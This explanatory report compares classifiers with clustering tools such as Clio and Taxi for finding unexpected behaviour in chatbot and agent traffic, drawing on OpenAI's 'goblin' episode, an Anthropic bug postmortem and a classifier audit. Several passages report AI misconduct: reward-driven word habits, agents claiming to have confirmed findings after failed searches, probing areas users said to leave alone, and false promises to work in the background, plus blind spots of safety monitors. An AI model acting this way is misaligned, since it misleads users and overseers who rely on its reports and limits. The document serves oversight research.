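People were the first to notice ChatGPT's growing use of "goblin" and "gremlin". After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar with them, and OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the two words a few times asked for them to be included. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. This didn't seem very worrying at the time.

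The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, some users complained that "goblin" was appearing in "almost every conversation". OpenAI investigated again and found a connection with "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Goblins were therefore about

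(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as common per response with Nerdy as without it. The telling facet was a product setting, which OpenAI could look up without having a model read anything.

The cause was a reward signal for playful language that OpenAI had used to train the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this signal tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own answers as training material could have reinforced the habit.

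OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees who tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, immediately noticed the mentions of goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. A search of GPT-5.5's training data also turned up mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

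Comparing how often each word appears before and after a release could have revealed the goblins without anyone knowing to look for them. Dar's tool Taxi does something similar for agents by listing the words most distinctive of each model. The method takes little compute, but new products and news events also change word frequencies, so someone would have to recognize "goblin" as unusual in a long list.

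### When the fault was in the servers

Sometimes the fault is in the system that runs the model, and the model hasn't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

- The first bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on August 5 and affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%.
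- The second, a faulty server setting, sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code.
- The third came from a flaw in a compiler, the software that prepares code to run on particular chips. It could make the model drop the most likely next word from consideration.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August because the reports persisted and became more frequent. The pattern was confusing because the bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms and the first bug affected users very unevenly. If a faulty server handled someone's request, it was likely to handle their follow-ups too, so some people had repeated problems while others had none.

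Anthropic's tests missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Clustering by topic would probably have missed it too, since a request's topic had little to do with which servers handled it. Comparing quality by server might have exposed the first bug, but only if Anthropic had recorded which server handled each request and had a sensitive enough measure of quality.

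Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can see users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. The company says these limits protect users but kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. Engineers therefore had the best access to failures that users had noticed and reported, the same bias as in Sheahan's method.

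Anthropic doesn't mention Clio in the postmortem. A facet about the assistant's conduct might have picked up stray Thai characters, but it would have been much less useful for detecting answers that were only slightly worse than usual. An engineer also couldn't have reproduced a bug from Clio's summaries.

Once Anthropic understood the character bug, it added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also planned more sensitive evaluations, continuous checks on its live systems, and tools for investigating user feedback without sacrificing privacy. It still asks users to report problems.

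### Grouping the steps of an agent

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and a summary of the whole run can easily omit a small fault in one of them. Taxi, the tool that Dar describes, instead clusters the embeddings of individual steps, using k-means in the simplest version. A language model names each cluster from a small sample rather than reading every step, so Taxi can cover millions of steps with little compute.

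Dar describes five cases that users at Rival found in real work:

| What the cluster contained | What was wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Searches that returned nothing | A tool silently failed to handle valid search patterns |
| Steps outside the assigned task | The agent investigated things that the user had told it to leave alone |
| Repeated lookups of the same fact | Every run rediscovered information that never changed |
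| Repeated attempts to use a missing tool | Nobody had installed the tool |
| Nearly identical login failures | Someone had revoked a credential that many runs relied on |

In the first three cases, the agents often or always finished their tasks, so the outcomes didn't reveal the problem. For example, when a search returned nothing, the agent tried something else. Only the number of identical failures showed that the tool was broken. The simplest version of the clustering found most of the cases.

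These cases show that the method can find real faults, but they are anecdotes from the company that built the tool. Dar doesn't say how many clusters people had to read to find these faults or how many false leads they followed.

A more detailed demonstration uses the security warnings mentioned earlier, which come from SastBench, a benchmark Dar helped create. The four agents produced 10,515 runs and 87,140 steps. Dar grouped the steps in two ways. The first used text patterns to separate behaviors, such as tracing data or recovering from an error. The second separated the steps by tool and then clustered their embeddings. Those clusters mostly reflected what the code was about, such as database queries or web forms. So embeddings can still sort by topic when the items being grouped are steps instead of conversations.

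The subject clusters showed that all four agents were right only about a quarter of the time on certain types of warning, including those about flaws in website code that runs in the browser. The behavior groups showed how each agent worked. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro often followed one attempt to recover from an error with another.

Dar also grouped mistakes within a run. A decision model, which returns probabilities for a fixed question instead of writing text, scored 11,760 steps for signs of a mistake. Taxi then sorted the 594 highest-scoring steps into 28 categories. In one example, an agent's search failed, but the agent announced that it had confirmed the vulnerability. Dar found agents drawing conclusions from failed or empty searches 5.6 times per 1,000 steps for DeepSeek R1 and not at all for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates are lower bounds because Dar categorized only the highest-scoring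 5% of steps.

Grouping by steps might also help with chatbots. In Sheahan's example of the assistant that asked eight times whether to go ahead, each question was short and probably contained little about the topic. So the eight questions could end up in one cluster with similar questions from thousands of other conversations. Longer replies would be harder to group this way because, as Dar warns, long blocks of code or text can hide the behavior an analyst cares about.

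### Starting from failures alone

Other tools leave out the successful runs. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) started from wrong answers on benchmarks. A language model compared each one with a reference solution or with correct answers from other models, where these were available, then identified the first major error and gave it a short label. The researchers grouped the labels with Microsoft's TnT-LLM method.

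Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied this method to a sample of about 7,000 failures across 83 models and 35 datasets, and found 17 broad categories. The second most common was leaving out something the question had asked for. They say researchers have paid little attention to this error, so the method can reveal neglected problems even on familiar tests.

Starting with failed runs makes faults easier to find. If 10% of runs fail, a fault that occurs only in failed runs is ten times as common among them as in the whole collection. There are also fewer runs to examine, so a model can look at each one closely.

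But the method would miss most of what Rival's users found in the first three cases, because many of those runs succeeded. It also can't show by itself whether a behavior causes failure. For example, if 60% of failed runs include a repeated search but 60% of successful runs do too, those rates give no reason to suspect that repeated searches cause failure. Taxi keeps both kinds of run, so an analyst can compare them.

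Starting from failures also depends on correct labels. In the SastBench data, all four agents gave the wrong verdict on 574 warnings, when about 120 would be expected if their errors were independent. Almost half of the 574 came from one software project. The benchmark labeled most of that project's warnings as false alarms, but when Dar looked at the code the agents had cited, it seemed vulnerable. Categories built from these failures could therefore describe mistakes in the benchmark instead of mistakes by the agents.

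## Testing the two methods and using them together

The closest published work to a direct comparison of classifiers and clustering is a late-2024 audit in which Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers.

### An audit of Anthropic's classifiers

The audit used a random sample of 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from October 31 to November 13, 2024. A Claude model gave each conversation a concern score from 1 to 5. A friendly chat about favorite books gets a 1, a heated but civil political debate gets a 2, and an explicit threat of violence gets a 5. Clio grouped the conversations into clusters, and Tamkin and colleagues compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

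The correlation between concern scores and flag rates across clusters was 0.71, where 1 would mean that all the clusters lay on one rising straight line. Squaring it gives about 0.5, so a straight line accounts for roughly half of the variation in flag rates between clusters. The clusters far from the line are worth examining because a high concern score with few flags suggests that the classifiers are missing something, and a low score with many flags suggests false alarms.

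| What the cluster contained | What the classifiers did |
| --- | --- |
| Resumes and job applications | Often flagged them wrongly, perhaps because they contain personal details and Anthropic bans tracking people |
| Programming questions related to security or networking | Flagged several clusters wrongly |
| Combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures | Often flagged them wrongly |
| Choosing profile pictures and headshots | Flagged them too often |
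| Translations of sexually explicit content | Often failed to flag them, although the content breaks Anthropic's policy |
| Requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence | Flagged 60% |
| Unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes | Flagged 31% |

Reviewers reading flags one at a time might eventually have noticed the resume problem. The missed translations are a more valuable find because reviewers normally don't read unflagged conversations. Engineers can also do more with a cluster of missed translations than with a single one, which could be an accident. The cluster suggests that the classifier handles translation badly.

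The 60% and 31% are flag rates rather than recall, since some conversations in these clusters may have been harmless. If only half of the role-play conversations broke the rules, and the classifiers flagged none of the harmless ones, a flag rate of 31% would mean a recall of 62%. Claude may also have refused to write the forbidden content in the conversations the classifiers missed, and Anthropic had other classifiers that the audit didn't cover.

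### How far to trust the audit

The audit used another model's judgments as ground truth. Tamkin and colleagues justify this with a check on 200 conversations, in which Claude's scores and human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84. But Anthropic's safety tools had already flagged half of those conversations, which makes agreement easier. If the human and Claude both ranked all 100 flagged conversations above all 100 random ones, with no ties, the correlation would be 0.75 even if their rankings within each half were unrelated.

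So the 0.84 is good evidence that Claude can tell alarming conversations from ordinary ones, but weaker evidence about borderline cases, where many of the classifiers' errors probably occur. The paper is also not quite clear about which model did the scoring. Its main text names Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its appendix lists the smaller Claude 3 Haiku for the step that extracts such scores.

Averages can also hide errors. If a cluster of 100 conversations contained ten harmful ones, and the classifiers flagged ten harmless ones instead, the flag rate would match the true rate of 10%, but recall would be zero.

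The bigger problem for finding unknown unknowns is that the concern score is itself a broad classifier, which rates how harmful each conversation looks in isolation. A bypass letter or a false promise to work in the background would get a 1 from Claude and no flag from the classifiers. The two methods would agree, and a cluster of such conversations would lie among the thousands of harmless ones. The published chart would not show that cluster, because it excludes those with an average concern score below 1.75. The audit can therefore expose a classifier's mistakes about harms that a model can recognize in one conversation, but it reveals little about behavior that both models rate as harmless.

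### Planting patterns to see who finds them

Nobody can directly calculate recall for unknown unknowns. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes the same difficulty for image classifiers. A researcher who knows only some of a model's weak spots can't tell how many a search has missed, or whether an unfamiliar result is real or a false alarm.

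One substitute is to plant patterns and check whether a method finds them. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) did this in *Domino*, in 1,235 settings that used photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each setting, they made a model do badly on a chosen subgroup of the data, for example by making the subgroup rare in the training data or mislabeling many of its members. The search methods received the data and the model's predictions, but no information about the subgroup. Earlier methods found the planted subgroup in at most 23% of the settings, and the paper's new method, also called Domino, found it in 36%.

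Plumb and colleagues first tested the methods on simple artificial images of squares, circles and text, which let them control every weak spot in the model. They then repeated the test with real photographs and a more lenient pass mark. The table gives the average share of planted weak spots that each method found.

| Method | Artificial images | Real photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
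| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot (Plumb and colleagues' own) | 88% | 48% |

All four methods found a smaller share of the weak spots when a model had several, and they generally did worse on rarer ones. Many of the failures came from merging several weak spots into one group. Two settings of the same method could do equally well on average but find different weak spots. An analyst choosing the number of clusters in chatbot traffic faces a similar problem, and can't tune that number without already knowing which behaviors there are to find.

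The percentages don't apply to chatbots. These methods used labels showing which images the model had got wrong, and ordinary chatbot traffic has no such labels. But language models can now summarize a conversation much better than these tools could describe a picture. The trouble with rare and merged patterns probably remains, since k-means also absorbs small groups into larger ones.

A chatbot company could run a test like this on its own traffic. One team would write 20 hidden patterns and insert them into a sample at different frequencies. Analysts who hadn't seen the patterns would then search for anything odd. If they found 12 of the 20, the estimated discovery rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. This would be a much harder test than Clio's reconstruction of 20 large categories, in which Claude was given the categories when it sorted the clusters.

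The testers would have to decide what counts as finding a pattern. Plumb and colleagues' stricter pass mark requires groups that are at least 80% pure and together contain at least 80% of the planted cases. A cluster holding 40 of the 1,000 bypass letters would fail, although 40 are plenty for an analyst to notice the campaign. That pass mark suits a company that wants to count the letters, but to test whether an analyst would notice the campaign, the testers should check whether the analyst described it correctly.

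A weakness of planting patterns is that someone has to invent them, so the test only measures how well analysts find things their colleagues could imagine. Changing the pass mark can't fix this.

### Reading a random sample

Another substitute is to have someone read conversations at random and note anything unexpected. If a behavior has frequency p, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest frequency that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

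p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

The last column below assumes the earlier pace of 480 conversations a day.

| Conversations read, with no case found | Upper limit on frequency | Cases that could exist in a million | Working days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 21 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 | 208 |

The reader doesn't need a list of behaviors to look for. If nothing in 10,000 conversations surprised her, the limit of 0.03% applies to the combined rate of all the surprises she would have recognized. If she finds one surprise, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

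But if she recognizes only a share r of the true cases, the limit rises to 3/(rn). If she spots half of them, the limit doubles, to 0.06% for 10,000 conversations. For the bypass letters, r is close to zero because each letter looks normal, so she can't set a useful limit by reading them one at a time, however many she reads.

A language model could read the 100,000 conversations instead of a person, but a company would then need to measure the model's r. It could estimate r by planting cases in the sample, which would at least show how well the model recognizes the kinds of behavior somebody thought to plant.

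### Estimating how much is still unseen

If reviewers read random conversations and find nothing unexpected, they can still put an upper limit on how common unexpected behavior is. When they do find some, they can use the Good-Turing estimate, introduced earlier as a rule for deciding when to stop testing. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025). If reviewers sort 10,000 random conversations by type and 120 types occur exactly once, the estimated chance that the next conversation is of a new type is 1.2%.

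The 1.2% is the combined frequency of all the unseen types, which could be a few hundred moderately rare types or many thousands of very rare ones.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper on why chatbots make up facts, restates a guarantee for the estimate. With N independent samples, the estimate and the true value differ by no more than

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N)

with probability at least 1 − γ. For 10,000 conversations and 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), this is about 5.1 percentage points, so the true value could be anywhere from zero to 6.3%. A million conversations would reduce the margin to about half a point. The guarantee covers even unfavorable cases, and the actual error will often be smaller, but a company that wants a firm promise about rare behavior needs a very large sample.

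The result also depends on what counts as a type. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that grouping texts by their wording puts paraphrases in separate groups, which increases the number of types seen once and makes the estimate too high. For instance, a letter against "the new bypass" and a note opposing "the planned ring road" could count as two new types. K-means causes the opposite error. With about 100 conversations per cluster, there may be no types that occur once, and the estimate would then be zero even if the clusters contained many surprises.

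Seeing a type once may not be enough to act on it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which deals with sensors and other machine-learning systems, extends the idea to situations on which a system has less data than a chosen minimum. A chatbot company could similarly estimate how much of its traffic belongs to types with fewer than 50 cases, which an aggregation threshold of 50 would hide.

None of these substitutes measures severity. A behavior with a frequency of 0.03% could be 300 people in a million greeting the chatbot in Latin, or 300 asking how few tablets they can get by on. Reviewers could rate the severity of only the surprises they find, and a severe behavior they missed might be no more common than a trivial one.

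### From a group to a correct conclusion

Even when a method finds a real group, the person looking at it can draw the wrong conclusion. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computer science students and an object-recognition model. Each student saw 12 groups of photos in which the model often failed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or broccoli, and wrote down where the model seemed to do badly. The researchers then collected other photos that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object.

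The students were right 35% of the time when they saw a random selection of the model's errors, 49% with groups from PlaneSpot, and 73% with groups from Domino. Only the difference between Domino and the random selection was statistically significant. These figures exclude 44 of the 180 descriptions because the researchers couldn't find enough photos that matched them.

Students' descriptions were no more accurate for tidy groups. When at least 15 of the 20 photos matched the student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the groups from the two tools. Students also interpreted the same photos differently. Three students saw each group, and all three agreed on only 25% of the groups, such as one showing broccoli on pizza. All three disagreed on 30%.

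Plumb and colleagues explain how a group of similar errors can mislead. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of zebras in photos that include people. A search for errors could return only the other 10%, and anyone who saw that group would think the model always misses zebras when people are present. Similarly, an analyst who finds a cluster of failed cover letters needs to look at the successful ones too before concluding that a chatbot is bad at writing them.

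This weakens one of the better results for Clio. Reviewers judged its titles accurate for 99% of ordinary clusters, but they were checking whether each title matched the cluster's contents. A title can match even when the analyst's explanation for the cluster is wrong, for instance when the analyst mistakes students who share a homework question for a spam network.

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) suggests a way to combine the two methods. Automatic grouping produces hypotheses, and a separate tool, in effect a classifier, tests each one by collecting all the examples that match a written description.

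More recent work has improved the grouping. *ProbeLLM* (2026) adds a description of the error to each failed question before clustering, so that questions on different subjects can end up together if the model failed in a similar way. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups test questions mainly by which models fail them. Saban used 18 models and 1,253 questions that at least one leading model had got wrong. About 87% of his clusters drew on more than one benchmark, compared with 40% when he clustered by the questions' text alone. For example, some science questions were grouped with math problems because the same models failed both.

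Saban then used the clusters to choose which questions to give a new model. He ranked the model's weaknesses much more accurately with 50 questions chosen this way than with 50 random ones, scoring 0.81 against 0.34, where 1 is a perfect ranking. But the test favors his method because the clusters also defined the weaknesses. With 500 questions, his method scored 0.82 and another selection method scored 1.00. A company could apply the idea to chatbot traffic by replaying the same conversations through several models, much as OpenAI's Deployment Simulation does with one. Neither of these 2026 studies used real chatbot traffic, so they don't show whether the better groups would reveal anything new in it.

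### A working cycle

A company that uses both methods can run them as a cycle. With the bypass campaign, it would go like this:

1. Explore. Clio groups a week of conversations, and an analyst notices a cluster of 40 letters against the same road.
2. Define. The analyst writes a description of the suspected campaign and tests it on conversations from outside the cluster, including letters that look similar but come from real residents.
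3. Build. An engineer turns the description into a classifier and has reviewers check a sample of its flags to estimate precision.
4. Track. The classifier runs on all traffic, and the company watches the flag rate for changes.
5. Explore again. Clio groups the conversations that no classifier has flagged.

Sumers and colleagues describe part of this cycle at Anthropic, where summaries of computer use helped the company decide which classifiers to build next. Anthropic was also extending the summaries to cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so that specialists could review how people used Claude and revise their ideas about likely threats.

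The last step changes little if the company has classifiers only for harms. If they flag 0.2% of traffic, removing the flagged conversations raises the frequency of everything else by only about 0.2%, so the analyst would see nearly the same clusters as before. If the company could also recognize ordinary uses that made up 80% of its traffic, removing those would make any remaining behavior five times as frequent. But this could also remove the surprises. Removing ordinary health questions would also remove the tablet questions, and removing coding help would remove every false promise made to a programmer.

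### Filtering first and clustering second

Anthropic has also combined the methods in the opposite order, using a classifier to narrow the traffic before Clio groups it. It did this after launching Claude's computer use in October 2024. Anthropic had tested the new ability for risks but didn't expect to have thought of all of them. Claude picked out conversations in which it had operated a computer, and Clio clustered a large sample of them. Tamkin and colleagues say that the safety team used the results to refine its protections, understand the possible harms and act against some accounts. They don't say which harms, if any, were new.

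The run before the 2024 US elections filtered by subject instead, keeping conversations about US politics and voting. Many of the resulting clusters were harmless, with titles like "Analyze and explain U.S. political system and processes".

A subject filter makes rare behavior easier to find, as in the medicine example, but it also limits what Clio can find. Suppose someone asks for a false notice that the road to a certain school will be closed on Tuesday, when the school is a polling place. The request doesn't mention politics, so the filter would probably drop it, and this attempt to keep people from voting would not appear in Clio's results.

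The computer-use filter is less likely to exclude surprises of this kind because it selects conversations in which Claude operated a computer, whatever the user's purpose. It would keep both a click farm and a software test. Filtering by a new feature, a product or a date therefore seems safer than filtering by subject when a company doesn't know what it is looking for.

### Where the cycle breaks down

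The cycle can't recover what Clio's summaries leave out, and clustering the unflagged conversations again with the same question will probably miss the same information. Changing that question, or facet, in each round would help more than repeating the run, although it wouldn't help with harms that occur only once.

A classifier trained on a cluster can also miss examples unlike those in the cluster. The 40 bypass letters that Clio grouped are probably the most alike, since Clio groups by similarity. A classifier trained on them might catch every similar letter and miss most of the other 960. If the engineer tested it on letters from the same cluster, its recall would look excellent. A text search for the road's name or a check of the accounts that sent the 40 letters could turn up more varied examples.

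The cycle is also slow compared with a campaign. If Clio runs weekly and the classifier takes another week to build, the council may have voted before the company flags the first letter. The classifier might still catch the operator's next campaign, but after losing a thousand accounts, the operator has good reason to change the letters.

False alarms accumulate as the company adds classifiers. If 100 classifiers each wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless conversations, and their errors were independent, together they would flag

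1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

of all harmless conversations. The company would need to retire or merge old classifiers, and an audit like Anthropic's could show which ones mostly flag resumes.

### A fair head-to-head test

A fair comparison would give both methods the same conversations and the same budget. Outside researchers would plant perhaps 40 patterns in a million conversations, divided among coordinated abuse, emotional uses and model failures. Some patterns would be on the company's list of known harms and others wouldn't, because classifiers would be bound to lose a test with only unlisted patterns.

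One team of analysts would work with clusters. Another would use the existing classifiers, along with a catch-all category and a model that can apply a newly written policy the same day. A third team would read randomly chosen conversations, to show whether either tool is worth using. All the teams would have the same number of hours and the same amount of computing. Each method would need several analysts, because Johnson and colleagues' students often disagreed about the same photos.

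The teams would submit written descriptions of the behavior they found. Reviewers who didn't know which team had written a description would test it on new conversations and rate how serious the behavior was. They should also check descriptions that match none of the 40 planted patterns, because these may be real discoveries. The results would include the share of patterns found at each frequency, the number of false leads per hour, and the number of innocent users' conversations that people had to read.

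Testing with more patterns makes it easier to tell a real difference between the methods from chance. If one method found 12 of 20 patterns and the other found 6, the difference could be due to chance. If they found 24 and 12 of 40, the difference would be hard to attribute to chance.

### Whether outsiders could run it

Outside researchers don't have a company's logs, but they can use public collections like WildChat. Sheahan and Carroll compared replayed WildChat conversations with real ChatGPT traffic for five OpenAI models, with at least about 200,000 real conversations for each. Another model graded the replies in 19 categories of failure.

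For recent models, the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average, and about 95% of them were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. WildChat also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although its conversations date from 2023 and 2024. For six categories related to agent work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading without it. The average error rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for cases where a model hid its uncertainty, because the evidence is often in the reasoning.

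This comparison is encouraging for outsiders who want to measure known failures, but it is less informative about finding new ones because the 19 categories were fixed in advance. Sheahan and Carroll also ran an open-ended version, in which GPT-5.4 flagged any behavior it rated as misaligned in replies from 15 models made by four companies. GPT-5.4 described each problem, but the published results only rank the models by how often it found one, so readers can't tell whether any of the problems fell outside the known categories. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

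Researchers could plant patterns in WildChat today and compare how well clustering and classifiers find them. They could read every conversation behind a result, which outside groups can't do with Claude's traffic. The test would work best for failures that show in a single reply. In a replay, the new model writes only the last turn and no user responds to it, so searching for annoyed users wouldn't detect failures in that turn.

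WildChat works less well as a substitute when testing the other two kinds of finding. People who agreed to publish their conversations may have kept their most personal problems out of them, which would affect any test of emotional use. The transcripts are also de-identified, so researchers would have trouble confirming that one operator was behind a group of accounts. They could plant an artificial spam network, but they would also have to invent the account data that investigators rely on.

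A company would have to provide the traffic for those parts of the test. In an arrangement like Anthropic's 2026 pilot with three outside groups, outsiders could write the planted patterns and score the results, while Anthropic's analysts searched the traffic.
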